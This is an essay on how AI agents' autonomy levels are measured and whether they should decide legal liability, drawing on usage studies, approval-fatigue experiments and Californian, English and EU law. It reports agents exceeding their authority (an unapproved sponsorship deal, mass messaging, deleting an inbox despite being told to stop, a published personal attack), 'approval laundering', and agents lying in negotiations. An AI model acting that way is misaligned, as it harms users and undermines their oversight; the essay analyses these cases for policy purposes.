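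The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier, although this figure then fell slightly. Running time alone is a poor measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes sooner without giving the user any more control.

OpenAI instead measures tasks by how long an experienced person would need to do them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for tasks given to OpenAI's agent, Codex. The share of individual users who requested at least one task estimated at more than eight hours of human work grew almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. In May, more than 70% of users delegated a task that would take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. These figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's,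 since an agent might do eight hours of human work in a few minutes.

People also run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more working simultaneously at some point each week. Antoine Buteau's *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, a summary of the findings, reports that the practice is far more common inside OpenAI, where 28.6% of staff ran at least five at once during the study week. At the 99th percentile, users accumulated 71 hours of agent running time in a single day. Someone with five agents cannot follow each one closely, even if every agent still waits for her approval at the same points.

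None of the scales above deals well with this. Zheng and colleagues come closest, because they grade a group of cooperating agents as one system. In ExxonMobil's data-repair system, each agent has a capability of 3, but together they reach 4. Grading agents as a group does not help when one person supervises five unrelated agents.

### How often people step in

In the Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code turned off individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although experienced users could also be interrupting more because they attempt harder work.

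Claude Code also stopped on its own. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, which fits the consultant level. In another 11% it stopped for approval, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access, both of which fit the approver level. Users of this one product therefore filled at least two of the roles that Feng and colleagues define.

The researchers had Claude classify nearly a million individual actions by customers' own agents. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% for those on highly complex ones. About 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000, seemed irreversible. These figures are rough because Anthropic could not see whole sessions or any checks its customers made later.

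Claude also rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Sending meeting reminders automatically scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records on request scored 3.2 and 4.4. A threshold based on autonomy alone would therefore cover the reminders before the record retrieval.

Counting approvals can also overstate how much control people have. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they pay more attention to some decisions than to others.

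Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than the shop owner would. Still, the result resembles the evidence about drivers supervising automation and suggests that many "approvers" are close to being observers.

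### When the level changes

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment, so an accurate level may not stay accurate if those change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends choosing autonomy separately for each class of task, where the expected harm balances the cost of review. The shop owner might sensibly let the agent correct spelling without approval but check every change to the payment form, so a single level for the agent would be wrong for one of those tasks.

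Claude Code users can also switch modes while they work, using a keyboard shortcut. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. In "auto mode", a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission.

Suppose the shop owner approves a plan at 9:00, while still approving every action. She switches to auto mode at 9:10, and manual approval returns at 9:40 after three actions in a row are blocked. At 10:00 she discovers that the agent has deleted a week of orders. A log might show the deletion at 9:25, when she was not approving actions, but the mistake might have been in the plan she approved at 9:00. A car's records raise a similar problem over a few seconds, but an agent's error may begin long before the harm,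 at a different level of autonomy.

A user may not know which mode she is in. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. This resembles the mode confusion that researchers have found in pilots and drivers.

A developer can change the autonomy level for many users at once. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The previous default required users to approve each action. Users who had already chosen a different default could keep it, so two customers with the same version could be at different levels.

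Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the change made the agent more autonomous, because the automated check is not the user. But in Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the feature, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. But if the findings are right, a threshold based on the user's role could have moved liability to the developer just as the product became safer.

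Frequent updates would make certificates hard to maintain. The same announcement included an outside comparison of Claude Code with Codex, using the versions available on 17 July. When Anthropic published it three weeks later, OpenAI had already released a new version of the Codex feature, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the results. A certifying body could approve minor updates with little review, as Feng and colleagues suggest, but it would first have to decide which updates were minor. A small code change to a default setting could take thousands of users out of the approver's role.

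## Could an AI agent's level decide who pays?

Such changes in an agent's autonomy level would matter much more if the level also decided who pays for harm. *Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper by Soder, Smakman and colleagues, drew on Britain's law on automated vehicles to propose a scale to help allocate liability. Interface published an expanded version, the fullest proposal of its kind, as a policy brief in April 2025.

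### Five levels and two starting points

An agent's level on this scale depends on how many kinds of task it can do, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach. Agents that do a few narrow jobs are near the bottom, and those with open-ended access and little human oversight are at the top.

The brief is inconsistent about the level at which liability starts to shift from users to developers. Its summary puts this at Level 3, but its main text keeps users liable up to Level 3 and puts the change at Level 4.

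| Level | Who is liable, in the summary | Who is liable, in the main text | Is strict liability justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Largely the user | The user | Probably not |
| 3 | Responsibility begins to move to developers | The user | Probably not |
| 4 | Responsibility is still moving to developers | Less the user | Depends on safeguards, such as sign-off for transactions |
| 5 | Developers bear more | Less the user | Possibly |

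This may only be a drafting error, but a statute would have to resolve it. Interface lists agents that need approval for financial transactions as examples of Levels 3 and 4. Many commercial products could therefore fall on the disputed part of the scale.

Interface offers the levels as "rules of thumb" for courts, which would usually still ask whether the user and the developer had each taken reasonable care. The user's share of liability would shrink as her control did, but it would not disappear. A legislature that wanted more certainty could go further than Interface proposes and turn the scale into an autonomy threshold.

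The brief also acknowledges that researchers do not yet have good tests of how autonomous an agent is in real use, that the British legislation was new and there was little evidence that it worked, and that heavier liability might discourage smaller developers. Interface warns that neither side should be "fully off the hook", partly because no official has checked that the agent is safe. The user therefore has to take care in choosing an agent, even if she will have little control over it once it is running.

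### How far the comparison with driving holds

Both British Acts depend on official approval of the car, although Interface describes them as classifying cars by their level of autonomy. The difference matters because approval includes a judgement about safety. A car that drove itself badly would be just as autonomous as one that drove well, but the minister should refuse to approve it, and the person in the driving seat would remain responsible. An agent's level includes no such judgement. If the law released users from liability at Level 5, someone could give her company's accounts to an unreliable Level 5 agent and leave its developer to pay for the damage. That might be fair if the developer had misled her, but not if she had ignored its warnings.

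Nobody authorises agents in this way. According to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026), an industry body with 40 members governs the standard that agents use to spend money, and the American government has issued no rules. Interface asks whether Level 5 agents should need authorisation for some high-risk uses. If they did, the law could base liability on authorisation, as Britain does, and use the level only to decide which developers had to apply for it.

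A driving feature also has a limited job in specified conditions, so officials know what to test. That is harder to specify for an agent with a browser and an email account, which might book a train and then argue with a supplier. This objection is weaker for an agent with a narrow task, such as issuing refunds of up to £50 for one shop, because a regulator could test it much as it would a motorway feature.

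People control a car by steering, accelerating and braking. Interface asks what the equivalents would be for an agent but does not answer. They might include approving a plan, limiting spending, withdrawing a password or pressing a stop button. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms have independently moved beyond a choice between approving and rejecting an action. Amazon's platform, for example, can ask a person to confirm an action or return control so the person can change its details. But there is still no common list of controls, so lawmakers have no ready way to define when a user is in charge. Some controls also work only in advance, unlike a car's brakes, which a driver can use until the moment of impact. Stopping an agent, for example, does not recall an email it has already sent.

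An agent can often hand over control more easily than a car can. A car may give its user only ten seconds to take over, but an agent can usually wait overnight for a reply. The law could therefore hold the user responsible for an action only once she has answered the agent's request. This would work less well for an agent that trades shares, because waiting could also lose money.

Another difference is the number of companies involved. One company may train the underlying model, another may write the software that lets it use tools, and a third may sell the finished agent. Interface would often make them jointly responsible, so that the victim need not work out which one was at fault. The companies would still have to divide the compensation between them. If the seller removed an approval step and so raised the agent's level, the company that trained the model could become liable for a decision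 it had no part in. Britain avoids much of this problem for cars by naming one company in each authorisation.

Courts are used to compensating the injuries and property damage that road accidents cause, but agents often cause financial or reputational harm instead. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a software maintainer's report that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The person running the agent had reportedly let it write blog posts and had not reviewed this one. Interface notes that liability usually requires material damage, and that harms such as lost job opportunities may not easily qualify. A threshold that moved liability to the developer would not help a victim whose loss the law did not recognise.

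### The sponsorship in Davos

In March 2026, the New York Times reported a case of financial harm, which Yao summarises. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a corporate sponsorship that Heyneman had not approved, at a price of 24,000 Swiss francs, or roughly $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

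An autonomy threshold could determine whether Heyneman or the agent's developer should bear the loss, but not how large the loss was. If the agent's promise legally bound him, Heyneman owed 24,000 francs. Otherwise, he had lost at most the 4,000 euros, and he had received something for them. Whether the promise bound him depends on contract law and on what authority he gave the agent, or appeared to give it.

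This example assumes that the promise was binding and that the agent had a setting that made it ask before committing him to any spending. Interface's examples suggest that such an agent would be at Level 3 or 4, and the example assumes Level 3 with the setting on and Level 4 with it off. In the real case nothing stopped the agent, so the setting would have been off. In an alternative version, it is on, a request reaches his phone at three in the morning, and he taps "approve" without reading it.

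| Where liability switches | Setting off: the agent agrees while he sleeps | Setting on: he approves without reading |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | The developer pays | The developer pays |
| Level 4 | The developer pays | Heyneman pays |

Both thresholds make the developer pay in the real case, but changing the setting shows a problem with each. If liability switches at Level 3, the developer pays even when Heyneman has approved the sponsorship, and would still pay if Heyneman had read every word and wanted it. If liability switches at Level 4, Heyneman owes 24,000 francs because he left a safeguard on, and would have owed nothing if he had turned it off.

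Switching liability at Level 4 would therefore give users a financial reason to turn off the approvals that might protect them. The developer would have the opposite incentive and could make approvals compulsory, which would be an improvement if people read what they were approving.

The setting's exact scope also matters. The agent promised to pay but apparently did not transfer any money, so a setting that covered only card payments would not have stopped the promise. The agent might still have counted as Level 3 because it needed approval for financial transactions. If liability switched at Level 4, Heyneman would then have had to pay for a commitment that the agent had never asked him to approve.

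A court applying a standard of reasonable care could avoid these results. Yao suggests that the developer, or whoever supplied or deployed the agent, might be liable for letting it negotiate without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Heyneman might bear part of the loss if he had knowingly given it blanket authority to make contracts. This standard seems fairer than either threshold, but Heyneman could not have known the outcome in advance.

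### Approving without checking

Making users liable for what they approve is easiest to defend if approval gives them real control. In Anthropic's experiment, testers usually approved even clearly dangerous commands, and other studies help explain why.

Many software developers believe they are more careful than that. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who used AI agents and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. People may overestimate how careful they are, or they may be more careful with their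 own files than paid testers are in a test environment.

People can also check an agent's work and still miss its errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily noticed errors that caused a visible failure but often missed those that passed the automatic checks, even when they felt highly confident. Some performed only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. An unwanted sponsorship is more like an error that passes the checks, because the agreement would look complete and nothing would have failed.

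Showing people more information does not necessarily help. In the studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a long record of an agent's steps. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, a request to send the message "Yes, we accept" looks harmless to a user who cannot see the terms.

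Most of this evidence concerns programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant as it dealt with email, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The assistant described each proposed action in plain language, including any amount of money.

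In one group, every action needed the participant's approval, and participants allowed 40% of the seven unrequested actions. In a second group, an automated reviewer handled routine actions and passed the others to the participant, who allowed 46% of the unrequested ones. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. When the assistant then asked them about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time.

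Part of that difference arose because people who had chosen "never" did not see the requests they would probably have refused. But this cannot explain all of it, since 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the third group overall, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

The people in Yan's simulation were not necessarily careless. No real money was involved, and some participants may have thought a lounge pass was a good idea. Someone who understands an unrequested purchase and approves it has made a choice, even if she would not have thought of it herself. The results are more troubling for actions such as reading private messages, which 35% of the first group allowed even though the task did not require it.

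### Permissions given once

Many users avoid repeated requests by giving broad permission in advance. Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that control the computer. Many had also written rules that always allowed programs in a language such as Python. Anthropic regards such a rule as practically equivalent to allowing every command, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can do.

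People do this for understandable reasons. A participant quoted in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) would rather do a task herself than check each of the agent's steps. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

Users who grant an agent broad permissions may not foresee the consequences. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the software engineer Chris Boyd gave an open-source personal agent access to his text messages. He said it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts. He had allowed it to send messages, but presumably did not expect it to send hundreds.

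*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not explain what the command would do to the files. Because the reports cover only cases of harm, they do not show how risky automatic approval is. But they suggest that a law should distinguish between a person who accepted a risk and one who had no practical way of seeing it.

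In Yan's experiment, broad permissions let through far fewer unrequested actions than individual approvals did. The participants who set their own rules mostly wanted to keep the decision for themselves, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, but they usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in that group, a person had approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

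### Not knowing whether the agent will ask

Some of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed were unsure how their agents decided when to request permission. One had approved an action, but the agent did something other than what they expected. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agent did, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that it was doing what it claimed.

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", expecting to approve each step. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to, so in practice she could only watch. Her instruction was in ordinary language, which the agent could fail to follow, whereas a permission setting can block an action until the user responds.

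This resembles mode confusion in a car, but the legal effect could be the opposite. If a driver wrongly believes her car is driving itself, she is liable without knowing it. But a user who wrongly believes her agent will ask before acting has a more autonomous agent than she thinks, so the developer would pay if the threshold depended on how the agent was actually operating.

She would be worse off if the threshold depended on the role the developer advertised. A product sold as "asks before important actions" might be assigned a low autonomy level even if its criteria for importance differed from hers. An autonomy threshold for agents would therefore need to define which actions require approval and who gives it.

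### Should a click return liability to the user?

There is a good case for holding people to what they approve. The user had the last chance to prevent the harm, and reading one sentence takes little effort. She may also know things the developer cannot, such as how much she can afford to spend. If a user's approval never counted, Heyneman could have read a request to spend 24,000 francs, said yes in the hope of making useful contacts, and made the developer pay when the trip disappointed him.

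But if every click returned liability to the user, she would be responsible for many harms that she had little real chance of preventing. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the testers would have borne the loss. The rule would also reward poor design. An extra request costs a developer almost nothing and would protect it from a claim, so developers would have a reason to ask about everything, even if people stopped reading the requests. The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated.

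Competition would limit this, because customers dislike interruptions and might choose an agent that asked less, but it would not help an employee whose company had chosen the software. Attackers could exploit the same weakness. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire people with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. It would be odd to treat a user deceived in this way as having accepted the loss because she clicked "approve".

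A better rule would return liability to the user only when the request for approval gave her a fair chance to refuse. The British law commissions set similar conditions for a self-driving car's transition demand. For an agent, the rule could require the request to state the main consequence, including any amount of money and who would receive it. The agent would then have to do exactly what the user had approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the agent carries out.

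Lawmakers could write some of these conditions as bright-line rules. For example, a court can easily check whether a request stated the price. Lawmakers would need a standard to judge whether the developer had asked so often that nobody could be expected to read the requests, because that is a matter of degree. Broad permissions also raise questions of degree. Yao argues that a user who knowingly chooses an autonomous mode may deserve a larger share of the blame, but that this should not excuse the developer for every legally serious act that follows.

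On this approach, Heyneman would have had to bear the cost if he had approved a request headed "Agree to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship", but not if it had read only "Send reply?", with the price in an attachment.

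## What do current AI liability rules use instead?

California, England and the European Union do not use an autonomy threshold to decide liability for AI harms. A California statute stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. In England, a panel of legal experts expects courts to treat autonomy as one fact among several. The EU's new product liability rules make manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, however autonomous the products are.

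### California removes one excuse

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's claim that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026), a law firm's commentary by Lee, Ryan and colleagues, recounts the case. When an agent does something nobody asked for, its developer may be tempted to make a similar argument that the agent acted on its own.

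California's Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. According to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), the Assembly approved the final text 78 to 0, and the bill became law in October 2025. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, wanted accountability for cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm", as she said in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

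The statute applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* describes AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" but sets no minimum level. The ban therefore covers both a program that suggests one line of code and an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

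As introduced in January 2025, California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* had no clause protecting other defences, so defendants could have feared that courts would read the ban broadly. The Legislature amended the bill that September, describing the changes as clarifying its effect on defences and evidence. The final text lets defendants raise any other defence, including disputing what caused the harm, arguing that nobody could have foreseen it, or showing that someone else was partly to blame.

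Suppose the shop owner's coding agent deletes a week of orders and she sues its developer. The developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that she told the agent to empty the folder, or that she ignored a warning and should bear part of the loss. If a customer then sues her over a lost order, she cannot raise the autonomy defense either, because she was the one using the agent.

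The statute takes the same excuse away from everyone involved and leaves the court to decide who pays, whereas an autonomy threshold would assign liability to one of them. Lee and colleagues point out that the statute does not create strict liability, so the claimant may recover nothing if everyone involved took reasonable care.

The boundary between the banned argument and the permitted ones is also unclear. A developer is still allowed to argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, even if the agent's autonomy is what made it unforeseeable. Courts will have to decide when evidence about foreseeability amounts to the banned argument. The ban will probably matter most to a defendant who knew that an agent was risky, released it anyway and has no stronger defense.

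### England treats autonomy as a fact to weigh

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI in July 2026, limited to harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind courts. It describes existing law, and Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that his team had "deliberately avoided" giving an opinion on what the law should be.

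The Taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous". CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which discusses the draft, explains that the term covers technology whose output is hard to predict from its input, whose reasoning is opaque and whose user has limited control. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reports that the final version kept the definition. Since all AI is autonomous on this definition, autonomy alone cannot determine whether the developer or the user is liable.

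The degree of autonomy matters later, when a court asks who caused the harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) compares an AI system's autonomous act to a criminal's decision to stab someone. The knife's manufacturer is not normally liable, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. If an AI system's act broke the chain in the same way, there might be nobody left to hold responsible.

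The Taskforce therefore thinks it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. As quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it adds that much will depend on what the system can do, "the level of autonomy" and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

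Pinsent Masons, a law firm, takes the Taskforce's statement to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. That would resemble an autonomy threshold, except that liability would shift gradually instead of all at once. But the statement applies to deployers as well as developers, and greater autonomy may be a reason to expect more supervision. A company that let an agent negotiate overnight without a spending limit might be liable because it knew how autonomous the agent was, whereas an autonomy threshold could shift liability away from that company.

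The Taskforce also treats general-purpose systems differently from Interface's scale. On that scale, an agent that can do more kinds of task tends to rank higher, which moves liability towards its developer. Developers of general-purpose models cannot foresee or test every use, so the Taskforce considers them less likely to be liable than careless users or developers of narrow applications. If someone misuses a general-purpose model to cause harm, its developer is unlikely to be liable unless the model was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse. The more general the model, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for its developer to be liable.

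Treating generality and independence separately can reconcile these positions. A developer can hardly foresee a particular misuse of a model that can write almost anything, but one who designs an agent to spend money without asking can easily foresee that it might overspend.

Contributory negligence, the English form of comparative fault, can reduce a careless user's damages, but the Taskforce emphasises that it can never be a complete defence. The Taskforce's examples of carelessness include ignoring an AI system's warnings and failing to step in when errors first appeared. Under an autonomy threshold, by contrast, a user just below the threshold might receive nothing.

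Negligence often matters only when no contract covers the loss. The Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability among the companies that build, sell and use an AI system. Unlike litigation, a contract can settle liability in advance. But the developer usually writes the terms, and a bystander has no contract with any of these companies.

English law offers a bystander little help if nobody was careless. The Taskforce thinks strict product liability probably applies mainly when AI is part of a physical product. In other cases without fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the victim bears it. This may change, because the Law Commission is reviewing how product liability applies to software.

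### The European Union asks whether the product was defective

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict product liability to software, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud. A company counts as a manufacturer if it develops an AI system commercially or puts its own name on someone else's agent. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

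A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The same test applies to a driver-assistance feature and a car with no steering wheel. Greater autonomy doesn't change who is liable for a defect, though it may change what safety people expect.

This makes it harder for a developer to avoid liability by telling the user to supervise. Under the directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, including use by someone who loses concentration while operating a machine. A carmaker that labelled its system Level 2 and told drivers to watch the road would still have to design for drivers who looked away.

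### Control and learning after sale

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product left their control. A toaster's maker, for example, is not liable for a defect introduced by a repair shop. The directive restricts this defence for software, because a manufacturer that can still send updates remains in control. The manufacturer can be liable for a bad update or for failing to provide one needed for safety, but not if it provided the safety update and the owner did not install it.

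The directive is therefore easier to apply to frequently updated agents than a certified autonomy level would be. If an update makes an agent dangerous, the developer is responsible for the defect whether or not the update changed the agent's level.

The same principle covers systems that learn after sale. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If learning changes the product substantially, it counts as newly put on the market when the change occurs.

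However, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. This "development risk" defence is hard to reconcile with liability for unexpected behaviour, and courts will have to decide how the two apply together. A developer might lose the defence once researchers had published evidence of the problem, even if its own engineers had not read it. Countries may also exclude the defence, as Finland does.

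The directive's bright lines concern matters other than autonomy. For example, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer itself. A seller that removes an agent's approval step before a payment may therefore become a manufacturer if the change increases the risk in a way the original developer had not foreseen. A company that supplied only the underlying model can defend itself by proving that the seller's design caused the defect. These rules can place liability on the business whose decision created the danger, which an autonomy level cannot do.

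### Easier proof, but only for some harms

The burden of proof stays with the injured person, but the directive lightens it. Suppose a self-driving car hits the man on the motorway. Once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence. If the carmaker doesn't, the court must presume that the car was defective. The judge in *Benavides* declined to make that presumption over Tesla's missing crash data.

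If the carmaker discloses its data, the man may still be unable to understand them. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of his injury, without explaining how the AI works. The court then presumes what he has shown to be likely, and the carmaker can try to disprove it.

Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective car owes the victim the whole loss even if the driver was also careless. It can then seek a contribution from the driver if national law allows it. The victim's own fault can still reduce the award. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share of the loss.

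These advantages apply to a limited range of losses, and many of the harms that AI agents cause fall outside it.

| Harm from a defective product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A car injures a pedestrian | Yes | Personal injury |
| An agent deletes family photographs that have no backup | Yes, for any resulting financial loss | The data had no professional use |
| An agent deletes a week of a shop's orders | No | The data had a professional use |
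| An agent promises 24,000 francs for a sponsorship | No | The loss is purely financial |
| An agent publishes a personal attack | Only if it causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Damage to reputation is not enough |

Contracts and national law govern losses the directive doesn't cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection for people with JPMorgan's position that the customer bears an AI agent's losses. The directive prohibits manufacturers from using contracts to exclude liability under it, but it doesn't make them liable for lost money.

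The new rules apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, so courts have had no chance to interpret them. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. EU countries must write the directive into national law, and by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Finland and Sweden had proposed making the presumptions easier to obtain than the directive seems to allow, so the same claim could succeed in one country and fail in another.

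### The directive that Europe withdrew

The European Commission had planned a second law for claims based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the 2022 proposal would have let courts presume a causal link in some AI cases and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Claimants would still have had to show fault. In 2020, Parliament had wanted strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, a stronger rule that would have created a threshold based on danger instead of autonomy.

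The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally withdrew it that October. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported that the Commission's stated reason was "No foreseeable agreement". The American vice-president had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argued that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Parliament's consumer protection committee later called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

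The withdrawal left people with purely financial losses to rely on national fault rules, without the proposed help in proving their case. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed these gaps and the case for new legislation. Other lawmakers disagree, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the centrist parties were divided over reviving the rules.

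### When nobody intended what the agent did

Some legal claims require proof of intention, which is hard to provide if an AI agent chose its own tactics. Suppose a company's agent tells a supplier that the company cannot pay more than £10,000, although its real limit is £15,000, and no employee told the agent to lie. Under the English Taskforce's approach, the supplier could sue for deceit only if a person had intended the false statement or been reckless about its truth, and had intended the supplier to believe it.

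*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, proposes treating an AI agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attributing it to the people and companies responsible for the agent. The paper compares this with how courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. An AI system would not become a legal person, and nobody could escape liability by blaming it.

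They suggest five factors for deciding when to do this:

- **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the agent's actions went beyond what a human directed.
- **Persistence:** whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles.
- **Reliance:** whether its design encouraged people to trust it.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain what it did.
- **Context:** whether it worked in a risky field or with vulnerable people.

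Autonomy is only one of these factors, and no level of autonomy is decisive by itself. Less evidence on the other factors would be enough for an agent used by children than for one used by engineers. The same conduct could also count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial, because the requirements for punishment are stricter.

In the example, the agent invented the spending limit itself, which supports treating the lie as intentional. The case for intent would be stronger if the agent repeated the lie after the supplier objected. But the factors have no fixed weights, so two judges could reach different conclusions. The factors also do not determine how the agent's developer and the company using it should divide the loss. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to the decisions each party made, which is sensible, but the court would still have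 to work out most of the division.

Their experiments may matter more than the factors. In fifty trials in which agents faced repeated failures, none abandoned its assigned goal, although some stopped trying to carry it out. In another experiment, agents used deception in negotiations. A company that knows about such results will find it harder to argue that an agent's deception was unforeseeable. Under the Californian and English approaches, liability could therefore shift towards developers and deployers as evidence accumulates, even if the law stays the same. How far it shifts depends on how precisely a court describes the harm, since deception in general is easier to foresee than a particular lie.

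Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that American senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for misuse of advanced AI models, partly to make companies work harder to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. They would hold both makers and users liable, which would add defendants without moving responsibility from one group to the other.

### The cost of finding out in court

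The strongest argument for a threshold is that people could know their legal position before any harm occurred. According to Wiggin's *Liability for AI Harms*, the English Taskforce began its work because of "genuine market uncertainty" about when developers and users would be liable. Under its 130-page statement, liability for autonomous systems depends on foreseeability, supervision and capability, and Freshfields doubts that these factors will often produce a straightforward answer. A company can read the statement and still not know whether to insure against a particular loss.

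This uncertainty can make developers too cautious or not cautious enough. A small company may abandon a useful product because it cannot estimate its liability, while a large one may release a risky product because it expects few victims to sue. Insurers also struggle to estimate liability, because without decided cases they have little evidence for setting premiums.

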